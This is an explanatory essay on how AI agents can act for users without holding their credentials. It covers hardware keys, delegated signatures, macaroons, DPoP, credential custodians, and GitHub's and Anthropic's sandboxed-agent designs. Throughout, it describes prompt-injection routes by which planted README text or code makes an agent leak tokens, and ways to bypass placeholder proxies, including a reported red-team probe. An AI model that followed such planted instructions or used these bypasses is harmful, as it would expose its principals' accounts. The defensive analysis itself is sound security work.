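Secure hardware can keep a key from all the software on the machine. A Trusted Platform Module is a chip that holds a private key and signs with it without revealing it. A hardware security module is a separate device that does the same job. SPIRE can use either to identify a machine. The server sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature against the public key it has on record. Someone who copies the machine's entire disk still can't sign the next number.

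Lampson and colleagues show how such a key can authenticate software as well as a machine. Their machine stores a private key that is readable only just after a reset. The start-up code hashes the operating system it is about to run and makes a new key pair. It uses the machine's key to sign a statement that the new key belongs to this machine running that operating system. It then gives the new key to the operating system, and the hardware hides the machine's key until the next reset. If the hardware didn't hide it, any operating system the machine ran could read that key and pose as any other. The operating system can continue the chain by hashing each program before starting it and signing a statement about the result.

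A hash identifies a program but not the text that the program later reads. This is enough for most software, because the program's code largely determines what it will do. But an AI agent's code and model weights have the same hash before and after the agent reads the doctored README, so the hardware would still attest to it afterwards.

Hardware also doesn't determine who may use the key. A program that can ask the chip to sign anything has the key's power, even though it can't copy the key. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that secure hardware confines keys but doesn't authorize any particular operation. Something must still decide which process may call the chip and for what, and on an ordinary machine the kernel does this. The agent can therefore do without a secret only because it uses a key that it can't read, through a local channel that an impostor can't use.

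### Where the first secret comes from

An agent that fetches credentials from a vault must first prove its identity to the vault. If it uses a token, somebody had to check that it was the right program before giving it the token. That check may have needed a secret of its own, which would have to be issued after another check, and the chain could continue indefinitely.

On Amazon's cloud, the program gets its identity from the daemon, which identifies it through the kernel. The daemon gets its own identity from the server, which relies on Amazon to identify the machine. Amazon can do this because it owns the machines. Somebody at the developer's company must also have logged in to rent the machine, probably with a password, but the agent never receives that password.

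Where no cloud company can vouch for the machine, SPIFFE offers alternatives such as a join token, a secret that the server generates and an administrator gives to the daemon. The token expires once the daemon has used it. The daemon also needs the server's public keys in advance so that it can recognise the real server. These keys aren't secret, but an attacker who replaced them with his own could pose as the server.

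Lampson and colleagues describe a way to set up a machine without giving it any secret. The new machine generates its own key pair and displays the public key. An administrator standing in front of it sees which machine the key came from and signs a certificate saying so. The private key has never left the machine. The setup depends on the administrator being certain which machine she is looking at. An eavesdropper who reads the public key gains nothing.

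So the regress ends with exclusive access to something physical, not necessarily with a secret that one party gives another. Maurer and Schmid reach the same conclusion from their axiom. Because cryptography can't create exclusive access, they argue, people have to establish it by other means, such as checking a passport.

### Whether the secret has only moved

Between companies on an open network, an arrangement described as "secretless" usually still depends on a secret, but the agent doesn't hold it. Instead, a custodian has a token, a server has a signing key, or a chip has a private key. On a single machine, a kernel can keep the agent's requests apart from everyone else's without a secret.

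Sometimes the secret moves to a custodian in name only. Yu and colleagues describe a custodian that encrypts its stored secrets but keeps the decryption key in the same place, so anyone who steals the storage gets both. An agent that can read its custodian's memory or settings is in much the same position as that thief, even if the system diagram shows the agent and custodian as separate.

Where the separation is real, moving the secret helps because the new holder is harder to trick into revealing it. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-ons that teach an agent new tasks), in which 520, about 3%, had exploitable and persistent credential leaks. A custodian can be a short conventional program that, like the kernel, doesn't follow instructions in a README, and it need not have any operation that returns the token. An attacker would have to find a bug in the custodian,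 whereas an agent that holds the token may reveal it in response to a persuasive sentence. Most of this advantage would disappear if the custodian were itself a language model that read the requests and decided what to do.

An attacker who takes over the agent also gains less, because he has no token to use after he loses control of the agent. While he has control, what he can do depends on which requests the custodian approves. If the custodian attaches the token to every request, he can use the developer's whole account.

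But a custodian that serves many agents is a more valuable target than any one of them. Someone who stole the SPIRE server's signing key could create an identity for any program that relies on that server, which is far worse than stealing one program's key for an hour. Maurer and Schmid warn that a single dishonest authority can likewise defeat a whole chain of certificate authorities. Moving the secret to a custodian is worthwhile if the lower chance of a successful attack outweighs the greater damage it would do. That seems likely when the alternative is a language model that reads strangers' text all day, but it depends on how well the custodian is built and guarded.

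The custodian must also recognise the agent, and the proof applies to the custodian as much as to GitHub. If the custodian runs on the same machine as the agent, it can use the kernel to identify the calling process. If it runs elsewhere and no platform confirms the agent's identity, it must either accept only requests that would do no harm if an impostor copied them or give the agent its own secret.

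## Giving the agent a key of its own

Researchers on mobile agents in the 1990s imagined a shopper sending a program to an airline's computer to buy her a ticket. The program couldn't rely on the kernel there to vouch for it, because the airline controlled the kernel. The airline could also read everything the program carried. If that included the shopper's private key, the airline could use it to sign orders for as many tickets as it liked. In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin asked whether a program could sign for its user on a computer someone else controlled without exposing her key.

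An AI agent usually runs on a computer that its principal has some reason to trust. But text planted by an attacker may get the agent to disclose anything it can read, so the principal should assume, as the shopper does, that an attacker will see whatever the agent holds.

### Signatures with limits built in

Scrambling the program so that nobody can find the key inside it isn't enough. The host (the computer that runs the program) doesn't need to see the key if it can give the program any message and get a signature back, as Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle explain in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, a survey of the problem.

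Sander and Tschudin therefore proposed what they called undetachable signatures, which join the signing step to an earlier step that writes the user's limits into the message. *Multi-agent system security for mobile communication* (Borselius, 2003) describes the idea with two functions. The function *f* turns an offer *x* into a message *m* that includes the user's limits, and *s* is the user's signing function. The program carries *f* and a combined function *g*, which applies *f* and then *s*. The host can compute *f*(*x*) = *m* and *g*(*x*) = *s*(*m*), but it never gets *s* by itself. If nobody can separate *s* from *g*, the host can only sign messages that *f* produces.

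Finding functions that nobody could separate was difficult. Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson report in *A pragmatic alternative to undetachable signatures* (2002) that Sander and Tschudin's own scheme proved insecure. In *Secure Transactions with Mobile Agents in Hostile Environments* (2000), Kotzanikolaou, Burmester and Chrissikopoulos claimed to have solved the problem with RSA, a widely used signature method from the 1970s.

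An RSA user multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n*, then chooses a public exponent *e* and a private exponent *d* that undo each other. To sign a number *m*, she raises it to the power *d* and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. This remainder, written *m*ᵈ mod *n*, is her signature. Anyone with *n* and *e* can check it by raising it to the power *e* and taking the remainder again, which gives back *m*.

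In Kotzanikolaou and colleagues' scheme, the user signs her limits in advance, and the agent then builds the offer into that signature. The small example uses *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, but a real *n* has more than 600 digits.

| Step | Calculation | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| The user hashes her name and her limits | *h* | 2 |
| She signs the hash and gives the result to the agent | *k* = *h*ᵈ mod *n* | 2⁷ mod 33 = 29 |
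| The host hashes its offer | *x* | 4 |
| The agent computes two numbers | *h*ˣ mod *n* and *k*ˣ mod *n* | 16 and 25 |
| The recipient raises the second number to the power *e* | (*k*ˣ)ᵉ mod *n* | 25³ mod 33 = 16 |

The agent never has *d*, but its final result matches *h*ˣ because *k*ˣ = (*h*ᵈ)ˣ = (*h*ˣ)ᵈ, which is the user's signature on *h*ˣ.

The recipient must compute *h* from the stated limits and *x* from the stated offer, then check the signature against *h*ˣ. If the recipient only checked that the two numbers it was given matched, anyone could pass by picking 5, computing 5³ mod 33 = 26, and presenting 26 and 5.

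### What a thief can do with *k*

Suppose the shopper's limits are one seat to Lisbon on 3 May for at most £200, and a thief copies *k*. With numbers of realistic size, he can't work out *d*, so he can't sign the user's email or mortgage. He also can't raise the price limit to £2,000, because the new limits would have a different hash, *h*′, and he would need *h*′ᵈ, which only the user can compute. Borselius reports an informal proof of this and thinks someone could turn it into a formal proof that breaking the scheme is about as hard as forging ordinary RSA signatures.

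The argument depends on the hash function. In the small example, if another set of limits hashed to 4, the thief could square 29 to get 16, the correct key for those limits, because 4 is the square of 2. A suitable hash function spreads its outputs over the whole range up to *n*, so that nobody can find limits whose hash is related to the old one in this way. Borselius notes that such functions are hard to build efficiently.

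The thief can still use the original limits to sign any offer, even one for a £5,000 seat. The RSA arithmetic works for any *x*, so the recipient has to check the price against the £200 limit. Borselius's introduction to the idea suggests that an offer that breaks the limits produces no valid signature, but in the RSA scheme this is true only if checking the signature includes comparing the offer with the limits. An honest bank would refuse the £5,000 payment, but the thief can get past it by staying within the limits. As Borselius points out, nothing in the scheme stops a host from signing several offers, or one that only just meets the user's requirements. The shopper could end up with three £199 seats when another airline was charging £60.

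A single completed signature also reveals *k*. The recipient knows *h*, and *k*ᵉ = *h* because *k* is a signature on *h*. In the small example, the recipient knows that *k*³ = 2 and that the signature *k*⁴ = 25, and can divide the second by the first to get *k*. Dividing by 2 mod 33 is the same as multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which is 1 mod 33. This gives 25 × 17 = 425, which is 29 mod 33, the agent's key. A similar calculation works whenever *x* and *e* have no common factor. With 65,537, a common choice for *e*, it fails for only about one offer in 65,537.

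This makes no difference to the airline, which had already seen *k* when it ran the program. But it lets a bank that checks the signature, or anyone who later finds the signature and the limits in a log, sign further offers under the same limits. The recipient can prevent this by accepting only one offer for each set of limits.

### Writing the limits in a certificate

Borselius and colleagues get much the same protection from ordinary signatures and certificates. The shopper already has her own key pair and a certificate from a certificate authority. To prepare the agent:

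1. She generates a new key pair for the agent.
2. She writes a certificate for the agent's public key and signs it with her own private key. The certificate contains her rules, *R*, makes clear that the key belongs to an agent, and expires soon.
3. She gives the agent its new private key, its certificate and a copy of her own certificate.
4. She sends the agent to the host over a secure connection.

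When the agent agrees to buy a ticket, it signs the agreement with its own key and sends the seller the signature and both certificates. The seller then:

1. checks the shopper's certificate with the certificate authority's public key;
2. decides whether to deal with her, and checks that the name in the certificate matches the name it was given;
3. checks the agent's certificate with the shopper's public key;
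4. checks that the purchase complies with *R*;
5. checks the signature on the agreement with the agent's public key.

If any check fails, the seller should refuse. The host can copy the agent's private key, but not the shopper's, which she never sent. The shopper can also secretly keep a copy of the agent's key, which matters if somebody later has to prove who signed. Claessens and colleagues describe a similar proposal from 1999, by Romão and others, in which the certificates expire so quickly that nobody needs a system for cancelling them.

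Borselius and colleagues compare how much computation the two schemes require, measured partly in exponentiations. An exponentiation raises one large number to the power of another, and is also the main computation in making an RSA signature.

| Who does the work | Undetachable RSA signature | Certificate for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Two exponentiations | One new key pair and one signature |
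| The agent | Two full-size exponentiations | One signature, possibly with a shorter key |
| The recipient | One certificate check and two exponentiations | Two certificate checks and one signature check |

Generating a key pair is the slowest step, but the user can do it before she needs the agent. Borselius and colleagues also suggested 512-bit keys for agents, reasoning that nobody could break one before it expired. This is no longer safe, because rented computers can break a 512-bit RSA key within hours. Shortening RSA keys also matters less now that newer signature methods use short keys.

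The stronger reasons to prefer certificates concern security. Both schemes depend on the recipient to enforce the limits, and both need a secure connection to deliver the agent, so the undetachable signature has no advantage there. The certificate method works with any signature scheme and relies on cryptography that people had examined for years. Borselius and colleagues thought the RSA scheme appeared sound but was new enough to need care. An ordinary signature also doesn't reveal the key that made it, so a seller that checks one purchase can't then sign another. However, the recipient has to handle a second certificate, and the user a second key.

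Neither method stops a dishonest host from making the agent accept a bad deal. Borselius suggests sending several agents to different hosts and requiring, say, three out of five to sign the same offer. Each agent has its own key, each certificate contains the number of signatures needed, and the seller waits until it has that many. This works if fewer than three hosts are dishonest. It would protect AI agents less well if they share a model and read the same planted web page, because whatever persuades one may persuade the others.

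### Deriving the agent's key from the user's

Proxy signatures combine features of the two methods. Masahiro Mambo, Keisuke Usuda and Eiji Okamoto introduced them in 1996, in *Proxy Signatures*. The user calculates the agent's key from her own, as in the RSA scheme, but the agent can use its key like any other signing key, as in the certificate method.

In their basic construction, everybody knows a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The user has a private key *s* and a public key *v* = *g*ˢ mod *p*. To make a key for the agent, she picks a random number *r* and computes:

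*T* = *g*ʳ mod *p*

σ = *s* + *rT* mod (*p* − 1)

She gives the agent σ and *T* and keeps *r* to herself. The agent doesn't know *r*, so it can't subtract *rT* from σ to find *s*. It signs with σ, and anyone can calculate the matching public key, *v* × *T*ᵀ mod *p*. For example, let *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *s* = 6 and *r* = 3. Then *v* = 8, *T* = 10, and σ = 36 mod 22 = 14. The agent's public key is 5¹⁴ mod 23 = 13, and a seller who knows only *v* and *T* gets the same answer from 8 × 10¹⁰ mod 23.

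The seller doesn't need a separate certificate for the agent's key, since *v* already connects it to the user. But this basic calculation doesn't limit what the agent may sign. Later designs add a hash of a warrant, which states the agent's permissions, to the calculation of σ. The recipient then has to read and enforce the warrant, just as it has to enforce *R*.

Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2009), in *Secure Mobile Agents with Designated Hosts*, use proxy signatures to correct a different weakness: the RSA scheme commits the shopper, but not the airline, to a purchase. The offer may include the airline's name, but anyone can type a name and hash it, so an impostor can make offers on the airline's behalf. Proxy signatures can solve this by having the host sign too, but Zhang and colleagues warn that many published designs were insecure. The designs also usually let any host sign, even one the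 user would never choose.

In their own scheme, the user lists the hosts she will deal with. She uses her private key to calculate a delegation token from the list and a warrant, and gives the token to the agent. A host on the list checks the token, then uses it and its own private key to sign an offer. A recipient can check with a single equation that the user issued the token, that the host is on her list, and that this host signed this offer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a host outside the list can't produce a valid signature even if it has the token, provided certain mathematical problems are hard and the hash functions behave like ideal random functions.

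A thief who copies only the token therefore can't sign with it. A listed host can still sign an offer that is bad for the user. The protection also depends on the host's private key staying secret. If an AI agent could read both the key and the token, instructions in a README could get it to send both.

### Passing on part of a permission

An AI agent often gives part of its job to another agent, which should receive only the permissions it needs. The first agent can sign a certificate for the second agent's key, with tighter rules than those in its own certificate. Whoever receives the second agent's request must then check every certificate back to the principal and confirm that no agent granted more permissions than it had.

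A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict but nobody can widen. Arnar Birgisson, Joe Gibbs Politz and colleagues at Google described it in *Macaroons* (2014). It uses a keyed hash, called HMAC, which works like an ordinary hash except that computing it requires a secret key. Suppose a code host supports macaroons and the developer wants to let her coding agent use one:

1. The code host has a secret key *K*. It computes *t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "token 81") and gives the developer *t*₀ and the label "token 81".
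2. The developer adds the restriction "only the shop repository". She computes *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "only the shop repository") and gives the agent the label, the restriction and *t*₁, but not *t*₀.
3. The agent wants a helper to read some files. It adds "read only, until 17:00", computes *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "read only, until 17:00"), and gives the helper the label, both restrictions and *t*₂.
4. The helper sends all of this to the code host with its request. The code host starts from *K*, repeats the calculations and compares its answer with *t*₂. If they match, it checks that the request complies with both restrictions.

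The helper can't remove "read only", because it would need *t*₁, which it can't find by running the hash backwards. It can add a restriction without asking anyone, which is convenient when agents create short-lived helpers mid-task. The Python Package Index, which distributes software written in Python, already issues upload tokens in this form.

Only someone with *K* can check a macaroon, so this method suits a service that checks its own tokens better than a seller dealing with strangers. Anyone can check a certificate chain with public keys. A plain macaroon is also a bearer credential, so if the helper leaks its copy, anyone who gets it can read the shop repository until 17:00.

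Adding a restriction is also voluntary, so a coding agent taken over by planted text can pass on *t*₁ unchanged. Separate restrictions also don't limit the whole task. As in Zhou and Zhang's shopping example, a restriction of "one item" on each of two copies would allow two purchases unless the shop kept a count across both.

### Tying a token to a key

A service can make a stolen token less useful by accepting it only from someone who also has a particular private key. The OAuth standard has an extension for this called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which Daniel Fett, Brian Campbell and colleagues set out in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (2023). It works in four steps:

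1. The client (the program that wants access) generates a key pair. It asks the authorization server, which issues tokens, for a token and signs a short statement with the private key.
2. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token linked to a hash of the public key.
3. For each request, the client signs a new proof. The proof contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
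4. The service checks the proof and confirms that the key that signed it is the one linked to the token.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign a proof without the agent's key. This helps AI agents, whose tokens often end up in conversation histories and error messages. If the agent sends the token to a dishonest service, that service can't use it at an honest one either.

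The protection is weaker against a thief who controls the agent. If the private key is in the sandbox beside the token, planted text can get the agent to send him both. Keeping the key in a chip prevents him from copying it, but he may still get the agent to sign proofs with later dates and save them. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random number that the service has just issued. The proof also doesn't cover the content of the request. A thief who has the token and tricks the agent into signing a proof for a request to the payments address can attach that proof to a payment of his choice, if the service hasn't already seen the proof.

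### Identifying the agent as an agent

An ordinary OAuth token shows that a user has granted access to a program, but it doesn't usually identify the program as an AI agent or specify the task the user gave it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues propose adding this information to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets a website confirm a user's identity through a company such as Google.

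Their design uses three tokens. The user's ID token is the one that OpenID Connect already provides. An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe what it is and how it should be used. A delegation token links the other two and records what the agent may do for the user and when that permission ends. A service that receives them can check which agent is calling, who it is acting for and whether it is permitted to make the request.

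This closely resembles the certificate method of 2002. The user's ID token replaces the shopper's certificate, and the delegation token replaces the agent's certificate with the rules *R*. One practical advantage is that people already use OAuth and OpenID Connect when they click "sign in with Google", whereas very few have their own signing key and certificate.

The hard part is writing *R*. If a person tells an agent to "sort out my travel for the conference", a service needs to know whether that includes a £900 hotel. South and colleagues suggest translating these instructions into precise permissions that software can enforce and people can inspect. If a language model does the translation, it can make mistakes, so someone should check the result before the agent starts work. The permissions also need to cover the whole task, or the agent will keep stopping to ask for more. Users who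 get tired of this will probably grant broad permissions from the start, which would undo much of the benefit.

These proposals make it easier for services to recognise agents and enforce limits on them, but they still leave a secret to protect, either the delegation token itself or the key the service ties it to.

### What the weak reading achieves

An agent can therefore act for its principal without receiving her key, so well-tested technology can satisfy the weak reading. The agent still has a secret of its own, and how much a thief gains by stealing it depends on what it permits and how long it lasts. If the key worked for an hour on one branch of the developer's repository, the thief could change only that branch during that hour.

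However, an attacker who has automated the theft can push bad code within seconds, long before the hour is up, and the code will still be there after the key expires. A short lifetime helps most against thieves who find the key later, in an old log or a backup. Narrow permissions help against both kinds of thief, but only if the developer can predict what the agent will need.

The target service also has to accept the agent's key and enforce its limits. GitHub can give registered apps tokens that cover selected repositories and expire after an hour, so the developer has a reasonable option there. A bank that only accepts its customer's password can't process a certificate that authorises the agent to pay one invoice. An intermediary would have to exchange the certificate for access to the account, and if it gave the agent the password, the agent would again hold the principal's secret.

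## Keeping the credential with an intermediary that acts for the agent

A bank that accepts only its customer's password can still carry out an agent's instructions if a custodian, a program outside the agent's reach, holds the password and logs in for the agent. The bank doesn't have to change anything, because it still receives the customer's password.

### One request, step by step

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype custodian that runs on the same machine as the agent. Suppose the coding agent has fixed the developer's bug on a separate branch and wants to open a pull request, which asks her to merge the branch into the main code. With a custodian of this kind:

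1. The agent connects to the custodian through a local socket. The custodian asks the operating system which process is at the other end and starts a session for it.
2. The agent asks to send one kind of request, to the address where GitHub accepts pull requests for the shop repository. It gives the name of the developer's token, since it doesn't have the token itself.
3. The custodian compares this with its policy. It can refuse, agree, or ask for further confirmation. If it agrees, it returns a handle, a reference that works only in this session.
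4. The agent sends the handle and the text of the pull request, with a sequence number, a fresh random number and the time.
5. The custodian checks that the handle is still valid and that nobody has sent this message before. It then checks the destination, the size and the fields in the request, and rejects any login details that the agent has tried to add.
6. The custodian adds the token and sends the request to GitHub.
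7. It removes any credentials from GitHub's reply, returns the rest to the agent and records what happened.

A thief who copies the handle to another machine can't use it, because the custodian accepts it only over the connection it belongs to. The operating system provides this protection, as it does for a file descriptor.

Jin and colleagues want the custodian to build a narrow request rather than forward whatever it receives, because an agent with a general forwarder could redirect requests or change their contents. They apply the same idea to SSH, the usual tool for running commands on a remote machine. A custodian could keep the SSH key and sign login requests for the agent, but the agent could then log in with few limits on what it did next. Their custodian instead checks that the remote machine has the expected key, then runs the approved command itself.

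Some custodians instead let the agent's programs work as if they had the token. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) explains how to do this with Google's hosted Gemini agents. GitHub's command-line tool checks for a token before it does anything, so the agent sets the token to the word "dummy". A proxy outside the sandbox then replaces this word with the real token in requests to GitHub. Docker's sandboxes and Anthropic's Managed Agents use similar placeholders. The method fails for programs that send something calculated from the secret instead of the secret itself. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* gives the example of Amazon's cloud, where a program signs each request with its secret, so a signature made with the placeholder is invalid.

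### GitHub holds back the agent's changes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub described in March 2026, runs the agent in its own container, isolated from the rest of the machine, and keeps the credentials in other containers. One contains a proxy that holds the token for the language model. Another contains a gateway that holds the credentials for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A firewall controls what the agent can reach.

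While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but not write to it. If it tries to open a pull request, a component called Safe Outputs saves the request for later. After the agent exits, ordinary code checks whether the workflow's author allowed this kind of change and whether the agent has exceeded its limit, for example three pull requests. The code also removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text. An attacker who controls the agent therefore can't change the repository immediately, and the agent can't revise a request after seeing a filter reject it.

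GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds a second AI agent, which checks the saved requests for leaked secrets and malicious code. Planted text might fool this agent too, but the agent can only pass or block a request and has no permission to write, so an attacker who fools it gets past one filter without gaining a credential. If the request passes, a separate job with permission for that kind of change carries it out.

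GitHub also warns that the proxy for the language model doesn't authenticate individual callers inside the agent's container. A malicious package that the agent installs could use the model on the developer's account, because its requests would go through the same channel as the agent's and nothing else would distinguish them.

### Anthropic keeps tokens in a vault

In Anthropic's Managed Agents, released in April 2026, the model and the harness run outside the sandbox, so code in the sandbox doesn't need the key for the model. For MCP tools, a proxy uses the tool's web address to retrieve the matching token from the vault described earlier. The firm Pluto Security examined the system from inside the sandbox and reports that vault credentials never enter it. But the agent could see environment variables, files the customer had added, and its own instructions, so a token in any of those places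 would be exposed.

| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Anthropic's Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tool credentials sit | In a gateway on the same virtual machine | In a vault on Anthropic's side |
| When changes take effect | After the agent exits and the checks pass | During the session |
| Who decides which actions need review | The workflow's author, within GitHub's fixed stages | The customer, tool by tool |
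| What the agent's network can reach | Domains on a list | Nearly everything, unless the customer restricts it |

### Can the agent read its Git token?

Git runs inside Anthropic's sandbox and has to log in to GitHub when the agent pushes code. Anthropic wrote in April that it wires the repository's token into the "local git remote" and that the agent never handles the token.

A Git remote is an address that Git stores in a text file, `.git/config`, inside the copied repository, and people often write a token into that address. If Anthropic did this, Git would read the token from the file when the agent ran `git push`, so the agent would never handle the token in its ordinary work. But any code in the sandbox could read the file too, and an attacker would only need to put a request for its contents in a README that the agent reads.

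Anthropic's other accounts describe a safer design. The *Claude API skill* confirms that Anthropic bundles *Managed Agents* with its coding agent as part of a reference text. A June 2026 copy of *Managed Agents* on a public software mirror states that the token never enters the container. Git's requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) says that GitHub tokens are stored in the vault. Anthropic's official guide, *Accessing GitHub*, explains what the token is for but not whether code in the sandbox can read it.

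These accounts would agree if the Git remote in the sandbox contained the proxy's address and no token. Anthropic may also have changed the design after April. The agent probably can't read the token now, because the aim stated in the April post was to keep tokens out of the sandbox's reach, and the June texts are more specific. But these are Anthropic's own descriptions. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by hi120ki, concludes that code in the sandbox can't reach credentials, but for Git it relies on the April wording, which doesn't establish this.

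A customer could attach a repository with a disposable token and search the sandbox's files, settings and environment for the token. Neither Anthropic's accounts nor hi120ki's review reports such a test, so they don't establish whether the token is accessible there.

The answer matters because *Accessing GitHub* tells customers to give the token GitHub's `repo` permission for work on private repositories. This permission covers every private repository the token's owner can use. Anyone who stole the token could reach all of them from anywhere. Code that could only use the proxy could reach only the repository attached to the session, and only while the session lasted.

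### Who holds the session token?

The proxy for MCP tools needs a way to identify which vault to open. According to Anthropic's April post, the proxy receives a token associated with the session, but the post doesn't specify which component holds that token. If a component outside the sandbox adds it, planted code can't copy it. If the token is inside the sandbox, the danger depends on whether the proxy would accept it from another machine.

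GitHub wouldn't accept the session token in either case, so the arrangement would still meet the wording of the middle reading, on which the agent holds nothing reusable that the target service accepts. But a thief who could use the token from his own computer could keep sending requests through the proxy until the token stopped working, which would give him much the same power as someone who had stolen a short-lived GitHub token.

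The published evidence is indirect and does not establish where the token for the MCP proxy sits or whether it works elsewhere. *Managed Agents*, a companion page in the same reference text, describes MCP calls as leaving from the session's container, so something in the container may identify the session. Pluto Security found that a network proxy checks a signed token on every outgoing request, and decoded tokens of this type during its tests. In a related product, Anthropic puts a session token in an environment variable, where a script can use it like any bearer credential.

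### Choosing the smallest permission

A custodian still needs rules about which requests to accept. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes deriving them from OAuth scopes, the permissions that a service already offers to outside programs. Each scope allows a set of tool calls. MiniScope starts with no permissions. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope works out the smallest permission that covers it. It then asks the user for anything she hasn't already granted, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. MiniScope checks every call and forwards the permitted ones with the user's credentials, which the agent never receives.

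Suppose a mail service offers four scopes, and the agent's plan is to read some messages and label them.

| Scope | What it allows | Number of tools | Does it cover the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read, search | 2 | No |
| B | Read, search, label | 3 | Yes |
| C | Read, label, send | 3 | Yes |
| D | Read, search, label, send, delete | 5 | Yes |

MiniScope treats a scope that allows more tools as broader and more sensitive, so it would choose B over D. With many services and scopes, it finds the least sensitive combination by integer programming, a standard method for problems where each option is either included or left out.

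But B and C both allow three tools, and neither contains the other, so counting tools doesn't settle the choice. Most people would still rather let an agent search their mail than send it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues use a cost model to choose between such options but don't discuss whether there is a single best answer.

MiniScope's security definition assumes an attacker who can choose the language model and plant data in every connected service. The system counts as secure if every call a service carries out falls within the permissions the user has granted by then. Its security depends on the user making sensible decisions and on each service behaving as its specification describes, but not on the model resisting prompt injection.

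Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Commercial language models asked to choose the permissions instead found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and open-source models did so 20–34% of the time. MiniScope added 1–7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. At 60%, a real person might start approving requests without reading them.

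### When the agent really lacks the credential

Zhou and Zhang call this pattern credential separation, and they group MiniScope with SUDP, Yu and colleagues' design for approving individual operations. The pattern requires more than moving a token into a vault. The intermediary must handle every use of the account, keep the credential out of what it returns, follow rules that the agent can't change, and identify whom each session is for.

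Pluto Security tried to get around Anthropic's network proxy by deleting the proxy settings, opening direct connections, and contacting the address where programs on a rented machine can often collect the machine's own credentials. All three attempts failed. But an agent that found another copy of the token could bypass the intermediary without breaking the network controls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents at work in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in start-up scripts, project folders and settings files that any user on the machine could read. The fix was to put the credentials in a separate container beside each agent, leaving none in the agent's own container.

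The agent can also bypass the custodian through systems outside its own machine. Many repositories automatically run newly pushed code, sometimes with access to the keys for the company's live website. The agent could push a test script that sends those keys to a stranger, and the push would look ordinary to the custodian. GitHub suggests extra checks for changes to automation files and package scripts, which are obvious places for this attack.

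Placeholders can also expose a credential if the proxy is allowed to send it to any host. Anthropic lets customers list the hosts that may receive the real secret in place of the placeholder. Anthropic notes that if a customer sets no limit, only the sandbox's general network policy controls where the secret can go. That policy is unrestricted by default, so planted code could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real secret on the way.

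A service's reply can also contain a secret. Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program uses the stored secret to obtain a session token, the token reaches the sandbox in full and the agent can reuse it. By default, the proxy also replaces placeholders in the body of a request. Given this documented behaviour, an agent could write the placeholder into a note on a note-taking service, which would save the real key as text that the agent could read back. Customers can prevent this by allowing replacement only in request headers, where most services expect the key.

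GitHub protects the rules by compiling each workflow into a fixed configuration before it runs. The firewall also drops its ability to change network rules before it starts the agent. With Managed Agents, the customer must keep its Anthropic API key away from the agent, because anyone with the key can create a session and attach any vault in the same workspace. In MiniScope, the user's answers change the rules, so the agent must not be able to answer for the user.

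A session can act for the wrong principal even if nobody sees a credential. Hi120ki gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each store a token for the note-taking service Notion in their own vault in the same Anthropic workspace. If Bob starts a session and attaches Alice's vault, his agent can read and change her notes, and Notion receives a valid request from her account. Anthropic warns in its console that anyone with API access can use a stored credential in this way. Hi120ki proposes a separate interface that identifies each user and attaches only that user's vault.

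### What the custodian costs

Because a custodian is a more valuable target than any one agent, Jin and colleagues suggest running it in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software on the machine can't read. Like other secure hardware, this would protect the keys but wouldn't stop the custodian from accepting a bad request.

The custodian may also have to read private data. Web traffic is normally encrypted between the sender and the service, so a proxy that adds a token must first decrypt the request. Pluto Security points out that Anthropic can therefore see the contents of everything the sandbox sends. A customer who runs her own proxy avoids this but must maintain and protect it.

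The custodian also needs rules specific to each service to decide which requests to allow. A rule based on web addresses can separate reading issues from deleting a repository if the two have different addresses. But GitHub also has an interface where every request goes to the same address and only the request body specifies the action. Rules for that interface have to check the body, and somebody has to update them when GitHub adds a feature.

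GitHub describes "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility" for agents without secrets. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and other programs, and installing them again in its container would duplicate work and require the firewall to allow more addresses. GitHub therefore lets the agent see much of the host machine's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. The tools keep working, but the agent can read any secret in a folder left uncovered. Because its changes are held back, the agent also can't open a pull request, see GitHub's automatic tests fail, and correct the code in the same run.

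Even a careful intermediary can approve actions that nobody has considered individually. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this to scopes, which permit a kind of operation, such as making a transfer, without fixing the amount or the recipient. Zhu and colleagues accept the same limit in MiniScope to spare users from constant questions. An attacker can still mislead the agent into making extra calls within a scope the user has granted.

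## Authorizing one operation at a time

An agent has less room to make extra calls if its principal approves one exact action instead of a kind of action. Suppose the developer wants her agent to pay a designer, Ana Silva. On her phone, she signs an instruction with her private key, then gives the agent the signed instruction: "Pay £40 from my account to Ana Silva, account 12345678, once. Serial number 7. Valid until 18:00 today." The bank checks the signature with her public key, pays Ana, and records serial number 7 as used.

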